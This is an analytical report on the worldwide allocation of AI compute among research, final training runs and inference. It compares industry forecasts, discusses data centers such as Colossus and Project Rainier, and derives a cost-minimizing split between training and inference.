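The leading developers have so far grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute by taking a larger share of the chips being made, but this cannot go on for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they can no longer increase their share, they can keep that pace only if the whole buildout accelerates, which Epoch AI thinks would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

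### What uses the rest

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that rent some of them out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and all except Meta are major cloud companies. The cloud companies' customers include the frontier developers and thousands of other businesses.

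Nobody has published a full breakdown of what those other customers do. Epoch AI suggests that they likely include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and companies working on models for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could take up to about 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute this takes.

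Advertising and recommendation systems are easier to estimate. At the end of 2025, Meta was running about 1.72 million H100-equivalents of its own, and its AI lab used about 0.89 million of them. That leaves about 0.83 million, mainly for choosing the posts and advertisements users see. A similar calculation for Google leaves about 0.74 million for internal uses outside DeepMind, such as advertising, maps and translation. The two remainders total about 1.6 million, or a tenth of the world's running capacity, which is more than Anthropic used.

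The chips Meta uses for recommendations count toward the AI buildout, but they are poor evidence of a bet on much more capable models. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and better recommendations increase that revenue directly. This is ordinary commercial demand that has little to do with chatbots. It includes training as well as inference, because Meta trains its recommendation models on thousands of chips.

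### Why Google's and Meta's division is uncertain

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab account for about 2.6 million of the five developers' 6.1 million, but neither parent company discloses how much compute its lab gets.

Google has said only that its cloud business used about half of its machine-learning compute, and Epoch AI points out that Google did not specify whether it meant power, money or computing capacity. The cloud half includes both chips rented to outsiders and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. In the other half, DeepMind's work is hard to separate from Google's older products. For example, Epoch AI counts the compute used for Gemini's summaries at the top of search results as DeepMind's, although those summaries also support a search business that long predates Gemini.

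Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. Generative AI could still have received more than half of the compute, because capital spending also covers things other than AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the spending is for AI and 51% is for the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all goes to the core business, recommendation systems account for only 21% of total capital spending. That is 30% of the AI spending, which leaves 70% for generative AI.

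Meta's priorities also changed during the year. In mid-2025, some industry analysts guessed that Meta used 50–60% of its chips for recommendations. The company then spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised their lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Nobody outside Meta knows how much of that compute the lab had received by December.

### From world capacity to final training runs

No source gives the share of world capacity that goes into the final training runs of frontier models. The estimate here is a rough original calculation that multiplies three other shares:

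final runs' share of world capacity = developers' share of the world × research's share of their compute × final runs' share of research

The low value for the developers' share assumes that all 20 million H100-equivalents were running, and the high value assumes that only 12 million were. The high value stays at 51% despite the correction above, to allow for some error in the developers' own totals.

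The share of compute used for research is known only for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it was about 48% at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic, which gives an average of 53% when weighted by their compute. The other three developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, have just over half of the five developers' compute. The middle value assumes that their research share is similar. If they put only 30% of their compute into research, the share for all five would be 41%, and if they put in 90%, it would be 72%.

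The final-run shares come from the estimates in the previous section, mainly those for OpenAI in 2024.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' share of world capacity | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| Research's share of their compute | 41% | 53% | 72% |
| Final runs' share of research | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| **Research as a share of world capacity** | **13%** | **20%** | **37%** |
| **Final runs as a share of world capacity** | **0.6%** | **2%** | **9%** |

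The estimate would reach 0.6% or 9% only if all three values were at their low ends or all at their high ends. If their errors are independent, a range of about 1–6% is more reasonable. The final runs' share of research is the largest source of uncertainty, because the calculation applies a 2024 share of spending, based mostly on GPT-4.5, to capacity at the end of 2025. The share may have fallen by then, given GPT-5's smaller final run.

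A separate estimate gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts one frontier training run at about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is running, and says such runs now last around two months. If each of the five developers did one such run a year, together they would use an average of about 2.1% of world capacity over the year. This probably overcounts the largest runs, but it leaves out all the smaller ones.

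Most of the world's AI data-center chips are therefore not training the next giant model. But all the research behind frontier models takes about ten times as much capacity as the final training runs.

### Inference was already ahead at Google and Meta

Inference already exceeded training in some earlier company figures, although claims that AI is moving from training to inference often imply that training used to dominate everywhere. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference accounted for 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and Meta's report of a 65% inference share for a language model in 2022.

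Google's figure covers all its machine learning, including established products with enormous numbers of users, while Meta's covers one language model, so it presumably leaves out most of the company's other research. Neither is a good guide to a frontier developer such as OpenAI, where inference was only about a quarter of compute spending in 2024.

Emissions from running a heavily used model can quickly overtake those from training it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use published emissions figures for BLOOM, an open language model, to calculate that about 137 million requests would produce as much emissions as its training did. A service handling a billion requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours. BLOOM itself had few users, so training remained the larger source of its emissions. The calculation also excludes all research outside that one model's training.

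### Five forecasts of the crossover

The earliest date for the shift to inference comes from Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026), which counts spending on managed AI services, where a provider runs the infrastructure for its customers. Training accounted for 74% of this spending in 2022. The two were level in 2024, and in 2025 customers spent $23.1 billion on inference and $16.3 billion on training. These figures probably exclude much of frontier developers' work. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12 billion on research compute in 2025, which would be nearly three-quarters of Futurum's training total if it were all included. Futurum sells research to technology vendors, and its announcement advises them to compete on the cost and speed of inference.

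JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* covers AI workloads in all the world's data centers. It describes training as the main AI workload in 2025, and JLL expects inference to overtake it in 2027, though the report does not explain how it measures a workload. JLL is a property company that earns money from data-center deals. It argues that inference will need sites in many regions, close to users, which would mean more such deals. But it acknowledges that this growth depends on applications that "don't yet exist at scale".

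McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies and investors on data centers, measures AI capacity by the power it needs. In *The future AI workload*, McKinsey puts worldwide demand in 2025 at 23.1 gigawatts for training and 20.9 for inference, and projects 62.2 gigawatts for training and 93.3 for inference by 2030. McKinsey says inference will overtake training "by 2030", but if both grow at steady rates, they cross around the end of 2026.

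ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) gives the latest date, 2033. ABI, which sells market data, counts only capacity used by external cloud workloads. This presumably leaves out Google's search engine and Meta's recommendations, which are mostly inference, but includes the research that OpenAI and Anthropic do on rented chips. ABI also expects many businesses to adapt existing models to their needs, which counts as training.

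The consulting firm Deloitte forecasts that inference will make up about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. It takes these shares from an article that Rodrigo Liang wrote for the World Economic Forum in January 2025. Liang then headed SambaNova, which designs chips for inference, so he had a commercial interest in a rapid shift to inference. Because he wrote the article in January 2025, his figure for that year was also a forecast, although Deloitte presents it as a level already reached.

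| Source | What it counts | Scope | When inference overtakes training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Spending | Managed AI services | 2025, after parity in 2024 |
| Deloitte | Compute, not further defined | All AI | After an even split in 2025 |
| McKinsey | Power | All AI in data centers | "By 2030"; about the end of 2026 at steady growth |
| JLL | Workloads, not further defined | All AI in data centers | 2027 |
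| ABI Research | Power capacity | External cloud workloads | By 2033 |

### Which disagreements are real

JLL and McKinsey mostly agree on when inference will overtake training, if we use McKinsey's yearly growth figures instead of its headline. Both have training slightly or clearly ahead in 2025 and inference passing it within about two years.

JLL and McKinsey disagree much more about how much data-center capacity AI uses. JLL puts AI at about a quarter of workloads in 2025, while McKinsey's figures put it at 53% of power demand. A quarter of JLL's total capacity for that year, about 103 gigawatts, would be roughly 26 gigawatts, compared with McKinsey's 44. At OpenAI's ratio of about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the 20 million sold worldwide would need about 22 gigawatts for the computing equipment. McKinsey may be counting power for cooling, older hardware or a broader range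 of software as AI. If the additional workloads are mostly training or mostly inference, they also affect McKinsey's split between the two.

The gap between Futurum and ABI has more to do with definitions. A company that buys managed inference pays for software and the provider's profit as well as chips, so inference can lead in dollars while training leads in gigawatts. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Futurum expects inference spending to be 2.5 times training spending in 2030, when ABI still expects training to use more capacity. For both to be right about the same market, a gigawatt used for inference would have to bring in more than 2.5 times as much money as one used for training. More likely, they cover different customers, disagree about growth, or both.

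Deloitte and McKinsey disagree about inference's share of AI in 2026. Both claim to cover all AI, but Deloitte gives inference two-thirds of compute, while McKinsey's growth rates imply about half of power. Both figures could be right only if chips used for inference did about twice as much computing per watt as chips used for training. McKinsey suggests that inference chips are likely to be less efficient in some places, because companies can reuse older hardware for inference.

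McKinsey's forecast also depends heavily on efficiency. It assumes that power demand for inference grows 35% a year, but McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* warns that better chips, smaller models and delays in getting power could reduce this to 4–7%. Inference would then need only 25–29 gigawatts in 2030. If training grew as forecast, inference would account for about 30% of AI power demand and would not overtake training.

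None of the five explains how it classifies the inference that developers do for research. Deloitte comes closest, describing the later stages of model development as a mix of training and inference. Counting that inference as research would put the crossover later.

The estimates for the five developers partly check the claim that training used more compute than inference in 2025. Those developers used about 20% of the world's AI capacity for research. For research and training to reach half of the total, everyone else would have had to devote nearly half of their own compute to them. That is possible for small developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, but less likely for social networks or companies that mainly run others' models. Inference may therefore have used more compute worldwide than research and training in 2025, even though research took half or more of compute spending at OpenAI and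 Anthropic.

### Will training keep pace?

Epoch AI does not forecast a clear shift toward either training or inference. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that frontier developers will increase compute for both four- to fivefold each year until 2030. One reason is that developers can improve results by increasing either, so neglecting one makes little sense.

Epoch AI's figures for the starting split are harder to reconcile. *AI in 2030* puts inference at 60–80% of compute in the allocations that companies had reported. Epoch AI's analysis of electrical power from about the same time divides AI power demand roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, which gives inference about a third. Leaving out experiments would raise that share to about half, so counting them explains part of the gap. The power analysis also states that it is unclear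 how the split will change.

Final training runs could take a larger share of the world's AI capacity even if inference grows quickly. The power analysis projects that the largest runs will need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030, when total AI capacity could exceed 100 gigawatts. At 100 gigawatts, one run would use 4–16% of the total while it lasted, compared with 2.5% in the estimate above. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether developers could get that much power.

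The strongest evidence for a shift toward inference is the growth in AI use. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the number of tokens that AI companies process grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. If inference started with a third of all chips and model size stayed fixed, growth at those rates would require nearly all chips within a year. Companies would have to raise prices, ration use or switch to smaller models long before then. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

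Token growth is therefore a poor measure of how many chips are moving to inference. The same analysis cites an estimate of about 5 billion tokens per second worldwide. Serving them all with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, would take only about 3–8% of the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips, by Epoch AI's calculations. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's compute, so this would be 1–3% of the total. But judging by their spending, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using about 9% of the world's running capacity for inference at the end of 2025. Larger models, uneven demand and idle chips could explain much of the difference.

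Chips are also improving at inference faster than their rated speed is rising. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of rated compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier, even if no chips moved from training to inference.

Even forecasts in which inference overtakes training show training growing. Futurum expects spending on training to rise 2.6-fold between 2025 and 2030, and McKinsey expects training's power demand to rise 2.7-fold. An industry-wide shift toward inference therefore does not mean developers have given up on larger training efforts. OpenAI planned to raise research to about 70% of its compute spending in 2026, when Deloitte expected inference to reach two-thirds of all compute. Both could happen because OpenAI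 used only about a tenth of the world's running capacity.

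## Can a data center's design show whether it was built for training or inference?

A data center's design can show whether it can handle large training runs, but reveals little about how much training happens there. Colossus, which SpaceX's AI company built in Memphis, and Amazon's Project Rainier both began as training projects. By October 2025, most of Rainier's chips were doing inference, and in May 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1 to serve its customers.

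### What each use needs

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model in sync. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them combine their results to adjust the model's parameters before the next step begins. One slow chip or link can hold up all the others, so training needs a very fast network and works best on identical chips. It doesn't need to be near users, because nobody is waiting for a reply. It can also resume after an interruption, because the software regularly saves a copy of the model.

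Because the chips in a training run work in step, their power use is also uneven. According to McKinsey, a training site's demand can rise or fall by 30–60% within milliseconds as the chips switch between calculating and exchanging data. At a 300-megawatt site with every chip on one run, demand would swing by 90–180 megawatts. Operators need batteries and oversized electrical equipment to absorb these swings.

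Serving is easier to divide, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. Its main bottleneck is often memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. To write each token, the chip must read all the active parameters. Suppose a model has 50 billion of them, stored at one byte each. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the reading takes 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.05. Companies therefore process many users' requests together so one reading serves them all, though combining too many makes each user wait longer.

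Serving also needs spare chips for busy hours and equipment that rarely fails. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic's core services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year.

The needs of training and inference overlap. McKinsey puts training at 100–200 kilowatts or more per rack and inference at 30–150. At the power use given earlier, a standard rack of 72 GB200 chips takes about 150 kilowatts, which fits both ranges. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so serving them also requires fast links, though only within a small group of chips.

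### What outsiders can see

Satellite images and planning documents can show a site's location, size, cooling equipment and power supply, but they don't show the network inside, the mix of chips or the work the chips are doing.

Location is limited evidence of whether a data center was built for training or inference. Training can go wherever power is plentiful, while inference benefits from being close to cities, and McKinsey finds that about 70% of new core cloud campuses combine inference with ordinary cloud computing. But power shortages also push companies toward places like Des Moines, where they can get electricity 12 to 24 months sooner than in the main data-center regions, so a remote site may have been chosen only because power was available. Being close to users also matters less for newer products, since an extra twentieth of a second makes no difference to someone whose agent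 will work for ten minutes.

Batteries are also ambiguous evidence. SpaceX lists the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries among its achievements, but large batteries can both absorb the power swings of training and keep a chatbot running when the grid fails.

A record of a site's electricity use would be more informative than its design. Sudden swings across the whole site would suggest synchronized training, while a slow rise and fall each day would suggest that the site is serving users. The local utility might have such a record. However, batteries could hide the swings, and a company could flatten the daily pattern by running research at night.

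### Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus in an old factory to develop its Grok models, and put the first chips into operation in 122 days. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Colossus and Colossus II as what the company believes are the largest AI training clusters on Earth. But its glossary defines an AI training cluster as a system for "training and running advanced AI models", so the term doesn't show how much of their computing is used for training and how much for inference.

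On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. It said this would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers". The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, on paid plans. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and let outside developers send more requests to its Opus models.

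This is good evidence that Anthropic needed the chips for serving, and the price is consistent with an urgent shortage. By June the agreement covered about 325,000 chips, some of them at Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. That is about $5.30 per chip-hour, well above the $1.30–3.30 in the 2025 survey cited earlier. However, Anthropic's announcement did not cover the chips at Colossus II. The announcement would also still be accurate if Anthropic moved customers' requests to Memphis and used the chips this freed elsewhere to train a model.

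Accounts differ on why SpaceX gave up the site. According to Ji, Musk said he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because his company had already moved training to Colossus II. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gives a less flattering explanation from unnamed people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away. Colossus 1 had an aging network and several generations of chips, while the newer sites were more uniform. Both accounts could be true, since these problems would be a reason to move training.

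The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the site's inefficiency mostly to its mix of chips, which the broker Mirae Asset estimated at about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. It reports utilization of 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

The mix of chips can't explain such a low figure. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a GB200 is about 2.53 times as fast, so the site's total would be about 251,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip had the same amount of work and the GB200s waited for the others, the site would perform like 220,000 H100s:

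220,000 / 251,000 = 88%

The mix would therefore reduce utilization from 40% to about 35%. If the 11% figure is right, most of the loss came from something else, such as the network, the software or idle chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so Mirae may have undercounted the newer chips. But even if a quarter of the chips were GB200s, the same calculation shows utilization falling only to 29%.

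These problems matter little for serving, because separate groups of chips can handle separate requests. The design did affect the use in this case, but someone who studied the site in 2025 would have seen a training cluster and could not have known from outside that it was poor at training.

SpaceX's other customers make the site's purpose even harder to define. Fortune (2026) reports that Google rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a developer that was still training its models in June, also rents chips from the company. The owner of a data center may therefore intend only to rent it out, with no single use in mind.

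### Project Rainier

Amazon built Rainier for Anthropic with its own Trainium2 chips, which it said were "built specifically for training". The launch announcement, reprinted by TechPowerUp, described a cluster for "distributed model training across hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips", but also offered the same servers to customers for inference.

*AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference when it opened in October 2025. Anthropic used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity. Amazon confirms that Anthropic uses Trainium2 for both purposes but doesn't give the split, so only one news report supports the claim that most of the chips were doing inference.

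Reports of Rainier's size conflict because they count different things. Amazon said that Rainier had nearly 500,000 chips and that it expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips in total by the end of the year. Albergotti attributed all million to Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier's main campus, in Indiana, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that the total speed was 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10^21 operations per second. If that is the combined speed of a million chips, each is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, and Epoch's estimate implies that the Indiana campus had around 760,000 Trainium2 chips.

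Rainier also shows that a single site can be misleading. It had about 42% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and research took about 60% of the company's compute spending that year. If research also used about 60% of the chips, but less than half of those at Rainier, it must have used more than two-thirds of the chips everywhere else. Someone who knew only about Rainier would then have thought Anthropic was mainly serving customers, when most of its chips were used for research.

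### How easily capacity moves between uses

Rainier's daily schedule is the clearest example of fungible capacity, which a company can move between training and inference at little cost. Suppose a site uses 90% of its chips for serving during the 14 busiest hours and 50% during the other 10:

average serving share = (0.9 × 14 + 0.5 × 10) / 24 = 73%

A visitor would find 90% of the data center's capacity running inference at noon and 50% at midnight. A company that built only for peak demand would still have spare capacity at night, so some training would cost it little more than the electricity.

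Small experiments and rollouts for reinforcement learning can use whatever chips are free. A large training run that needs 100,000 chips working in sync is less suited to this, because it loses time whenever it stops.

Software makes larger moves possible. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built a system that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment, but once such a system exists, each further move should be much cheaper. OpenAI's shift of chips away from Astra, described earlier, shows that a developer can redirect capacity within a week, at least between research projects.

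Whether chips can be switched to another use depends on contracts as much as software. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX telling regulators that the capacity Anthropic rented "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that its business did not depend on the contracts and that it need not publish them. At that time, either company could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, neither can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Until then, SpaceX can't take the chips back for Grok, however well they would suit it.

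Companies can also train across several sites, but this depends on the network between them. The volume of data is a more likely cause of SpaceX's trouble over 10 miles than the delay in sending it. Light takes only about 0.08 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fiber, and McKinsey says training can tolerate delays of up to 100 milliseconds between neighboring regions. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of adjustments to exchange. A link that carries 1 terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them, and if the chips had to wait that long after every step, they would be idle much of the time. Developers can buy faster links or have the sites exchange results less often. A satellite image therefore can't show whether a group of distant buildings is one training cluster or several independent serving sites.

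Switching a cluster from training to inference is usually easier than the reverse. A cluster with a fast network can also answer users' requests, but older chips with slow links can't easily handle a large training run.

### Chips made only for inference

Some chips are much harder to move. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips to produce tokens very quickly. Groq's original chip relies on 230 megabytes of extremely fast memory on the chip itself, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of slower memory next to its processor. This largely removes the bandwidth bottleneck but leaves little room for training:

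| Task for a model with 70 billion parameters | Memory needed | H100s | Original Groq chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, at 1 byte per parameter | 70 gigabytes | 1 | about 300 |
| Training, at roughly 16 bytes per parameter | 1,120 gigabytes | 14 | about 4,900 |

Training needs more memory because the chips must also store the adjustments to each parameter and a record of earlier adjustments. The figures leave out other working data, which would increase both chip counts.

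A company that buys many chips it can't train on must expect to run a lot of inference. But that inference could still be for research, such as generating rollouts or running researchers' agents. If a chip can do both training and inference, as Trainium2 can, its advertised purpose is weak evidence of how it will be used.

### Which signs are worth using

| Sign | Can outsiders see it? | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
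|---|---|---|---|
| Remote site with plentiful power | Yes | Training | Power shortages push serving to the same places |
| Very large batteries | Yes | Training | They also provide backup power |
| Sudden power swings across the site | Perhaps the utility can | A synchronized training run | Batteries can hide them |
| One fast network joining tens of thousands of chips | Only if the owner or a supplier discloses it | The owner wanted to be able to train large models | The site can also serve users |
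| Old chips and slow links | Only through disclosures or leaks | Serving or small research jobs | The owner may have planned to train there |
| Inference-only chips | Sometimes, from purchases | Inference | The inference may be for research |

The network connecting the chips is the best sign of what a company intended when it designed a site. Inference doesn't require tens of thousands of chips to work in step, so a company that pays for a network that lets them do so probably wanted to train large models there. But the design only shows how large a training run the company wanted to make possible. A company that planned one two-month run a year would need the same network as one that planned to train all year.

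## What split would a company choose if it only wanted to minimize costs?

A company that only wanted to serve its customers as cheaply as possible would still spend heavily on training, because extra training can make a model cheaper to run. Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that such a company should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference.

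Erdil started from the apparent coincidence that a year of serving OpenAI's models took about as much compute as training a large model, although either could have taken many times more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained large models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

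### How training and inference replace each other

A developer can make answers cheaper by training a smaller model on more data, which researchers call overtraining. It can also prune a model by removing the least important parameters and training the model again. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, calculate that pruning a model to a tenth of its size, a fifth at a time, takes about 4.5 times as much training compute.

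A developer can also shift compute from training to inference by training less and having the model do more work on each question. The model can reason at length, or make several attempts and keep the best. Repeated attempts work especially well when a computer can check the result with little compute, such as by testing a program.

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each method to cut training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Erdil simplifies this by treating the two factors as equal.

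A later paper, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), supports the general idea. The researchers studied 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and gave each the same inference budget per question, so a model a tenth as large could make ten times as many attempts. The best results came from models that were much smaller and trained on much more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. But the researchers fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their result shows how to use each budget, not how to divide money between them.

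Developers seem to be making this trade. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the sizes of released models with the sizes the standard rule would recommend for their training compute. Relative to the recommended size, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months.

### Deriving the split

Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used for all its inference over its life. Suppose customers get the same performance as long as

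T^a × I^b = constant

The exponents a and b measure how strongly performance depends on training and on inference. The company wants to minimize T + I.

If it raises T by 1%, it can lower I by about a/b percent without affecting performance. The change costs 1% of T and saves a/b percent of I. The company should keep adding training as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal. At that point T = (a/b) × I, so

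T / I = a / b

training share = a / (a + b)

If a tenfold increase in training cuts inference tenfold, then 10^a = 10^b, so a and b are equal and training gets half. If the same cut takes a hundredfold increase in training, then 10^(2a) = 10^b, so b is twice a and training gets one third.

In Erdil's example, a company spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. With an even exchange rate between the two, a tenfold increase in training cuts the inference needed for the same performance to a tenth, so the company could spend 10 on each, for a total of 20 units instead of 101. A very uneven split would be cheapest only with a very uneven exchange rate. For the cheapest split to put ten times as much into inference as into training, a tenfold increase in training would have to cut the inference needed by only about a fifth.

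The formula also applies to spending. If an operation costs three times as much in inference as in training, a company with an even exchange rate still spends half its budget on each, but three-quarters of its operations go to training.

Applying the formula to the largest tradeoffs that Villalobos and Atkinson found gives these shares:

| Method | Training compute | Inference compute | Implied training share |
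|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times more | 5 times less | 37% |
| Pruning | 5 times more | 10 times less | 59% |
| Searching through possible moves in a board game | 40 times more | 40 times less | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, answers costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more | 67% |

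These shares use each method's average exchange rate across its whole range, but a company's best split depends on the rate for the next small change, which may differ.

Missing the cheapest split by a little costs almost nothing. With an even exchange rate, a company that spends 60% on training instead of 50% pays only 2% more for the same performance. At 75% it pays 15% more, and at 90% it pays 67% more. A company minimizing costs would therefore avoid extreme splits but have little reason to prefer, say, 45% over 60%.

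The formula also implies that a company minimizing costs will train more when it expects more demand, even if it has no plan to improve performance. Suppose a company spends $1 billion each on training and inference, and then expects four times as many requests. With the same model, inference would cost $4 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If the company instead doubles its training to $2 billion, it can get the same performance with half as much compute per answer, so inference costs $2 billion and the total falls to $4 billion.

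### Newer evidence on the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla compared two groups of models, one trained with ten times as much compute as the other. To reach the same score on a set of difficult science questions, the group with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and the group with more needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14. A factor of 14 implies a cost-minimizing training share of 54%.

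Even the factor of 14 overstates the extra compute, because it counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and training data equally, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. Its answers would take about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger model's, and the training share would be 40%.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning must increase 100-fold to match the gain from a tenfold increase in inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Increasing inference 100-fold raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much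 inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

This would limit training to a third of compute only if reinforcement learning made up nearly all of training. At first it was a tiny part. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raised the total cost of training by only about 9%, yet improved performance as much as tripling inference. A company minimizing costs would make that trade. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

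Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that Ord's estimate relies on few data points and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. It cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. An improvement of that size would make the exchange rate roughly even again.

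### How growth raises the training share

The derivation compares costs over a model's whole life, but company accounts record costs year by year. The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends Erdil's argument to adjust for this difference.

Suppose a model costs as much to train as to serve over its life, and the company pays for training a year before the serving it supports. Serving costs $1 billion this year and grows fourfold a year. Next year's serving will cost $4 billion, so the company spends $4 billion on training now, and training is 80% of this year's total. If the company pays for training only half a year ahead, serving costs double in the meantime and the training share is 67%. In general,

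training share now = (a/b) × g^L / (1 + (a/b) × g^L)

where g is the yearly growth factor for serving costs and L is the lead time in years. With an even exchange rate, the results are:

| Yearly growth in serving costs | Half-year lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Twofold | 59% | 67% |
| Fourfold | 67% | 80% |
| Tenfold | 76% | 91% |

An example Amodei gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast fits the last row, although he used it to explain profits. In it, a developer spent $1 billion training a model last year. This year it spends $1 billion running the model, earns $4 billion in revenue from it, and spends $10 billion training the next one. The first model makes a $2 billion profit over its life, but the company loses $7 billion this year, and training is 91% of its compute spending. If the next model also cost $1 billion to train, training's share would be 50%.

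Slower growth therefore lowers the training share even if the company's aims stay the same. In the first example, suppose the company expects serving to double after next year instead of quadrupling again. Next year it will spend $4 billion on serving and $8 billion on training. Its training budget will double, but training's share will fall from 80% to 67%.

The right lead time depends on how long training takes and how long the model stays in use. For GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues count four months of research before release, which they call a conservative assumption, and about four months of service afterward. The midpoints of these periods are about four months apart, so fourfold annual growth would give a training share of 61%. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months would not make economic sense.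 A model trained for nine months and then served for a year would have a lead of about ten and a half months, giving a training share of 77%.

The lead time's effect on the split depends on how fast serving costs grow, and they can grow much more slowly than use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. If customers used ten times as much of the same capability while its cost fell tenfold, the company's serving costs would stay the same and the lead time would not affect the split.

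### Where the tradeoff stops

The exchange rate between training and inference compute holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI. A model can be too small to learn rare or complicated tasks, however long it trains. One estimate that Ruiloba Portilla cites puts the limit at about 30% of the size the standard rule recommends, which would reduce inference compute by a factor of only about 3.3. Adding inference compute also has limits. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that the models using the most tokens usually did not score best.

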